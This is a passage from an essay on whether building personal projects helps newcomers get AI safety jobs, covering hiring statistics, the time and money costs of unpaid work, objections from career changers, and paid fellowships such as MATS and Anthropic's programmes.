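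Suppose able candidates pass this interview 80% of the time and the others 20%. Of the 350 people with projects, 64 able candidates and 54 others pass, so the chance that someone who passes is able goes back up to 54%. The reply therefore works, but the employer must hold 350 interviews to learn what it used to learn from the projects alone. Few safety organisations have the senior staff for that. Most are likely to interview only some of those people, and a reference is an obvious way to choose which. Vaccari cites a study by Cui and colleagues (2025), which found that employers similarly turned towards work histories as written applications became less informative.

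Employers also disagree about whether to test candidates with or without AI. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) asks candidates to write the first draft of an application themselves, then lets them refine it with Claude, the company's AI model. Anthropic forbids AI in take-home tests and live interviews unless it says otherwise, because it wants to see how people think in real time. Kidd said in January 2026 that some companies had begun to allow AI in coding interviews, since staff use it constantly at work. MATS's own coding tests still checked for it. He said MATS was considering tests that allow AI, but that these are harder to design and mark. A candidate who built a project largely with coding agents should therefore be ready to do some of the same work without them.

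### Success stories

Newcomers often hear about proof of work from people for whom it worked. Suppose the employer in the first version of the worked case hires ten able applicants with strong projects. Each can truthfully say that they did a project and then got the job. The employer turned down another 85 applicants with strong projects, including 40 who could have done the job, but people are less likely to write a post about being turned down.

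Nanda was running a team at Google DeepMind at 26 without a PhD. He told 80,000 Hours that this was "mostly luck", together with being good at taking and making opportunities. In a fast-growing field, he said, people can quickly become some of the most experienced, for reasons that have little to do with how good they are. He entered interpretability when it was tiny, an advantage that someone copying his early projects today wouldn't have.

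Hiring managers have a related problem, because they see only how the people they hire perform. If nearly everyone on a team had an impressive project when hired, the manager can't tell whether people without one would have done worse. Psychologists call this range restriction, and it is hard to correct for even with good data. Sackett and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, the technical article behind the revised figures, that their field overcorrected for it for decades and so overestimated the validity of many selection methods by .10 to .20. To learn how well projects predict performance, a safety organisation could score every applicant's public work when they apply, hire a few people who had none but did well on the work test, and a year later compare how everyone it hired has performed.

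## What does it cost, and whom does it suit badly?

Google DeepMind's old test for research engineers was a replication in a few hundred hours, which suggests a realistic size for a first serious project. Three hundred hours is seven and a half weeks of full-time work, or thirty weeks at ten hours a week around a job. To finish before MATS closed applications for its coming winter round on 6 September 2026, a full-time newcomer could have started in mid-July, but someone with a job would have needed to start in early February. A three-month project like candidate B's takes about 500 hours, or about a year at ten hours a week.

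People who do the project full-time also give up pay. Seven and a half weeks' pay is about $11,000 at the rate MATS pays its fellows. It is about $32,000 before tax for a software engineer earning the San Francisco Bay Area median, which was $222,000 a year in 2020 according to 80,000 Hours.

Computing costs little compared with the lost pay. The steering experiment on GPT-2 Small runs on an ordinary laptop. To study a current open model with a few billion parameters, a newcomer might rent one powerful graphics chip for 100 hours at $3 an hour and pay $50 for a larger model to rate the outputs, for a total of $350. Rental prices vary a lot, but even tripling the hourly rate would only bring the total to $950. Bigger experiments can cost far more. MATS gives technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing, which few people could afford on their own.

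Presenting the work can cost more than doing the experiments. *Career transition in 2025 to pursue AI, particularly AI safety research/engineering* is a funding request on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. The applicant, a career changer, had turned a master's thesis into a workshop paper that a large AI conference accepted, but could not afford the trip. They estimated that flights, food and a room would cost about 1,500 (they gave no currency).

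### The dispute over unpaid work

Pauliina addressed *Stop Applying And Get To Work* only to people with a sufficient financial safety net. One commenter advised people to be able to live without a salary for at least six months longer than they expect to need, and preferably a year longer, so that they never feel short of money. By that rule, a full-time project of 300 hours calls for about eight months of living costs. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide from May 2026, puts the median time for the whole move into the field at a year or more, which would call for at least eighteen months of living costs.

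Few people with children or large debts have a financial safety net. One commenter had seen people pressured to leave their jobs or degrees, and feel uncommitted if they stayed, when leaving would have put their whole family in financial trouble. Another advised anyone in that position to focus on earning money, then either live on the savings later or give some of the money to support someone else's work. Several people pointed out that the safety net matters mainly to those who would quit a paid job. One of them had organised mentoring programmes and led a project at AI Safety Camp, an online research programme, in their spare time.

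One reader suggested that organisations link to the post in their rejection letters. Another objected that an applicant could take this to mean that the organisation wouldn't fund the work but would happily let them do it for free. The objector considered calling this an "insult" or "exploitative" but didn't settle on either word. The first reader still supported the idea, provided the letter asked only for what made sense in the applicant's circumstances.

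*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a September 2026 review of rejection letters from more than twenty organisations, found that doing work in public was among the most common recommendations. This advice can be circular. One of Pauliina's readers applied to a course to learn machine-learning engineering and was rejected, with a note that their GitHub page was sparse and a suggestion to fill it with safety projects. They couldn't do those projects until they had learned the skills they had applied to learn.

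Pauliina replied that applications are unpaid too, so people might as well spend the time on a project. She is right, but the amounts of time differ. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an applicant known as yeedrag logged about 61 hours on applications to seven programmes, including 22 hours on MATS and 9 on SPAR, a part-time programme. Skipping all seven would have freed enough time for a fifth of a 300-hour project, and yeedrag would have lost three offers. (Most applicants should expect fewer offers, because yeedrag already had a first-author paper and an internship in testing AI systems for weaknesses.) Doing a project instead looks better for people who face longer application processes. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a single job, according to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a report on interviews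 with 18 experienced people trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side.

She also replied that organisations act in good faith and would gladly hire a volunteer who is already doing the job well. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) is less encouraging. Marais, a freelance web designer, led a redesign of the events page at AISafety.com and rebuilt another organisation's whole website, both unpaid. After six months of treating her paid work "like a side project", she had promising leads but no contract. Plex's volunteer, Bryce Robertson, ended up in charge of AISafety.com, so the same website provides an example for both sides of the argument. Six months is a short time, and Marais was hopeful. But she had also heard "whispers of exploitation", and one commenter said that a field with a real shortage of generalists wouldn't expect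 months of free work from them first.

Whether unpaid work is exploitative depends largely on who benefits. A newcomer who publishes a small study keeps the code and can show it to any employer. When a volunteer rebuilds an organisation's website, the organisation benefits immediately, while the volunteer gets a portfolio piece and perhaps a reference. The charge is therefore much more serious against an organisation that relies on months of skilled free work, especially if it could pay, than against an adviser who suggests a personal project.

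### People the advice fits poorly

An engineer who has spent ten years securing a bank's systems may be unable to publish any of that work. A side project would take them as much time as it takes anyone else, and would show a beginner's work in a new subject rather than the experience that makes them worth hiring. Some would also need their employer's permission to publish the project. Former colleagues can vouch for them, but a safety organisation probably doesn't know those colleagues' standards. A work test seems a better route for such people, because it lets them show their skill without disclosing anything.

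Mid-career applicants often have plenty to show but don't know what employers want to see. In the interviews behind *New talent is coming to AI safety*, nine candidates said they didn't know which signals mattered, and three organisations said they had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field. One candidate with ten years in product management was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count or whom to build it with. Most of these candidates came forward after an earlier article on the same problem, so frustrated people are probably overrepresented in the sample.

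Marais also doubted the common advice to start writing publicly. Ben West, who hires generalists, agreed in the comments. He thought candidates should show that they have already done well at the kind of work they want, which rarely means writing about it. He admitted that this is hard for generalists, whose best work tends to go unnoticed in the running of an organisation.

A project solves only some of the problems facing people from other countries. *On-ramps for mid-career non-Anglophone entrants to AI safety* is by an editor who worked in Russian-language media for fifteen years and now lives in the United States. The editor has published small tools and test sets for evaluating AI systems, and thinks a visible project can partly make up for a foreign degree or an unfamiliar CV. It can't supply money or contacts, though, and the editor considers contacts the hardest barrier because a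 person can do so little about it alone. A remote ticket to a conference in London or Berkeley gives access to the talks, but not to the corridor conversations that lead to work. Language is another obstacle, especially for anyone whose evidence is a write-up in English, because readers may mistake an unfamiliar way of arguing for imprecise thinking.

The editor also makes the most general objection to the advice, which is that people who can study, volunteer and build things for six months with hardly any income are relying on savings, family or a partner's salary. Employers who reward the resulting work are therefore partly rewarding applicants for having that financial support.

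Newcomers without a mentor risk spending their time on the wrong project. 80,000 Hours says that learning independently is "fairly tough for many" because it offers less structure and guidance. It recommends getting feedback on the choice of paper before putting more than about 100 hours into replications, which is ten weeks at ten hours a week. A short email asking for feedback at the start could prevent someone from spending those weeks on the wrong paper.

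In policy, the objection was that newcomers lack the necessary network and could do harm. Pauliina had gone into a form of policy advocacy herself, after about two months of reading convinced her that an international agreement on limits for AI was the most promising goal. To avoid doing damage, she tried to learn from others, chose work with quick feedback, and counted on well-informed people to tell her if she was causing harm. These are good habits, but the last depends on knowing such people, and the newcomers who don't are the most likely to cause harm. Answering a government's public consultation is safer, since officials have asked for comments and can easily ignore a weak one. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* lists answering one among the things anybody can start this week.

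### What lowers the cost

People can get some help before they get into a fellowship. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, and BlueDot both offer grants to people who want to leave a job and move into AI safety, though these involve applications too. BlueDot also runs a 30-hour online project course, which takes a tenth of the time estimated for the project above. The EA Hotel, which housed Pauliina while she worked, offers free or cheap food and accommodation. Applicants can also reuse the work they did for an application. *Honest take on AI safety programs* describes how its writer was turned down by almost every programme, kept developing ideas from the work tests, and eventually had a paper at a NeurIPS workshop.

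Mentored programmes help more, and the best of them pay well. The terms below come from the programmes themselves, the *Roadmap* and Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*:

| Programme | Length | Pay | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | About three months, part-time and online | None | About 20% |
| MATS | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | 5.7% (summer 2026) |
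| Astra | Five months | $8,400 a month | 3–10% (estimate for paid fellowships generally) |
| Anthropic Fellows | Four months | $3,850 a week in the US | At most 1.6% (autumn 2025) |

For the people they accept, the paid programmes remove nearly all the costs described so far. An Anthropic fellow in the United States earns about $67,000 over four months, has a mentor, and gets roughly $15,000 a month for computing. More than 200 people have taken part in the fellowship since early 2025. Anthropic reports that over 65% have published work from it and over 35% joined the company full-time. MATS fellows can apply for an extension of six to twelve months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of applicants get one.

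Paid fellowships can be hard to get into even when they have no formal entry requirements. Anthropic says that its fellows don't need a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning. Yet the *Roadmap* estimates, from anecdotal evidence, that the median person accepted to a full-time paid fellowship already has a first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference, or the equivalent. Both can be true because a programme with no formal requirements still has to choose 32 people from over 2,000. The *Roadmap* therefore recommends that most newcomers start with part-time, unpaid programmes such as SPAR, and expects them to need several in a row before they have a strong result.

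So for most people who follow that path, selective programmes move the unpaid work earlier. They remove it for a few, such as the MATS fellow who had no safety project and got in partly because of papers in mathematics and planning. Part-time programmes also make the unpaid stage easier, since participants can keep their jobs and have a mentor to stop them from wasting months.

Location and hours exclude other people. MATS normally requires 40 hours a week in Berkeley or London, although its *Frequently asked questions* allows for remote or part-time places in some circumstances. There are a few paid routes elsewhere, such as the *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* in Cape Town, whose 2025 round offered $3,000 a month and private accommodation for three months.

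*On-ramps for mid-career non-Anglophone entrants to AI safety* proposes paying newcomers for small, well-defined tasks, such as building an evaluation or translating a safety resource. Funders may reasonably hesitate to pay people who haven't proved themselves, but the paper argues that a small task limits the risk and gives the organisation work it can check. Paid tasks would suit people with jobs and families better than a fellowship, and would give employers direct experience of the candidate, which they value most.

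Anthropic has gone furthest in accepting achievements from other fields. In November 2026 it was taking applications for a Residency aimed at professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and staff-level engineers (a senior grade in software companies). Applicants need no background in machine learning, and residents get time to study it. They spend six weeks, three months or six months on a problem that Anthropic's researchers have outlined, paid at $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Even the shortest placement pays about $40,000, for fewer hours than the unpaid 300-hour project.

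Anthropic reasons that as AI models improve, research depends more on setting an agenda and judging what is worth doing, which senior people in quantitative fields often already do well. Their past work is evidence of this skill, so they can learn machine learning after they arrive. A similar post, Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, is open to philosophers, cognitive scientists, economists, and experts in policy and law, and pays $100,000 to $167,000 for four months. It requires a PhD or equivalent research experience and permission to work in the United States. Fellows mostly test and improve how Claude reasons in their own fields.

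Neither post would help Marais or the Russian-speaking editor, whose experience is in design and media. Applications to the Residency closed on 22 November 2026, so it is too early to know whether its residents will become useful safety researchers faster than people who began with small projects at home.
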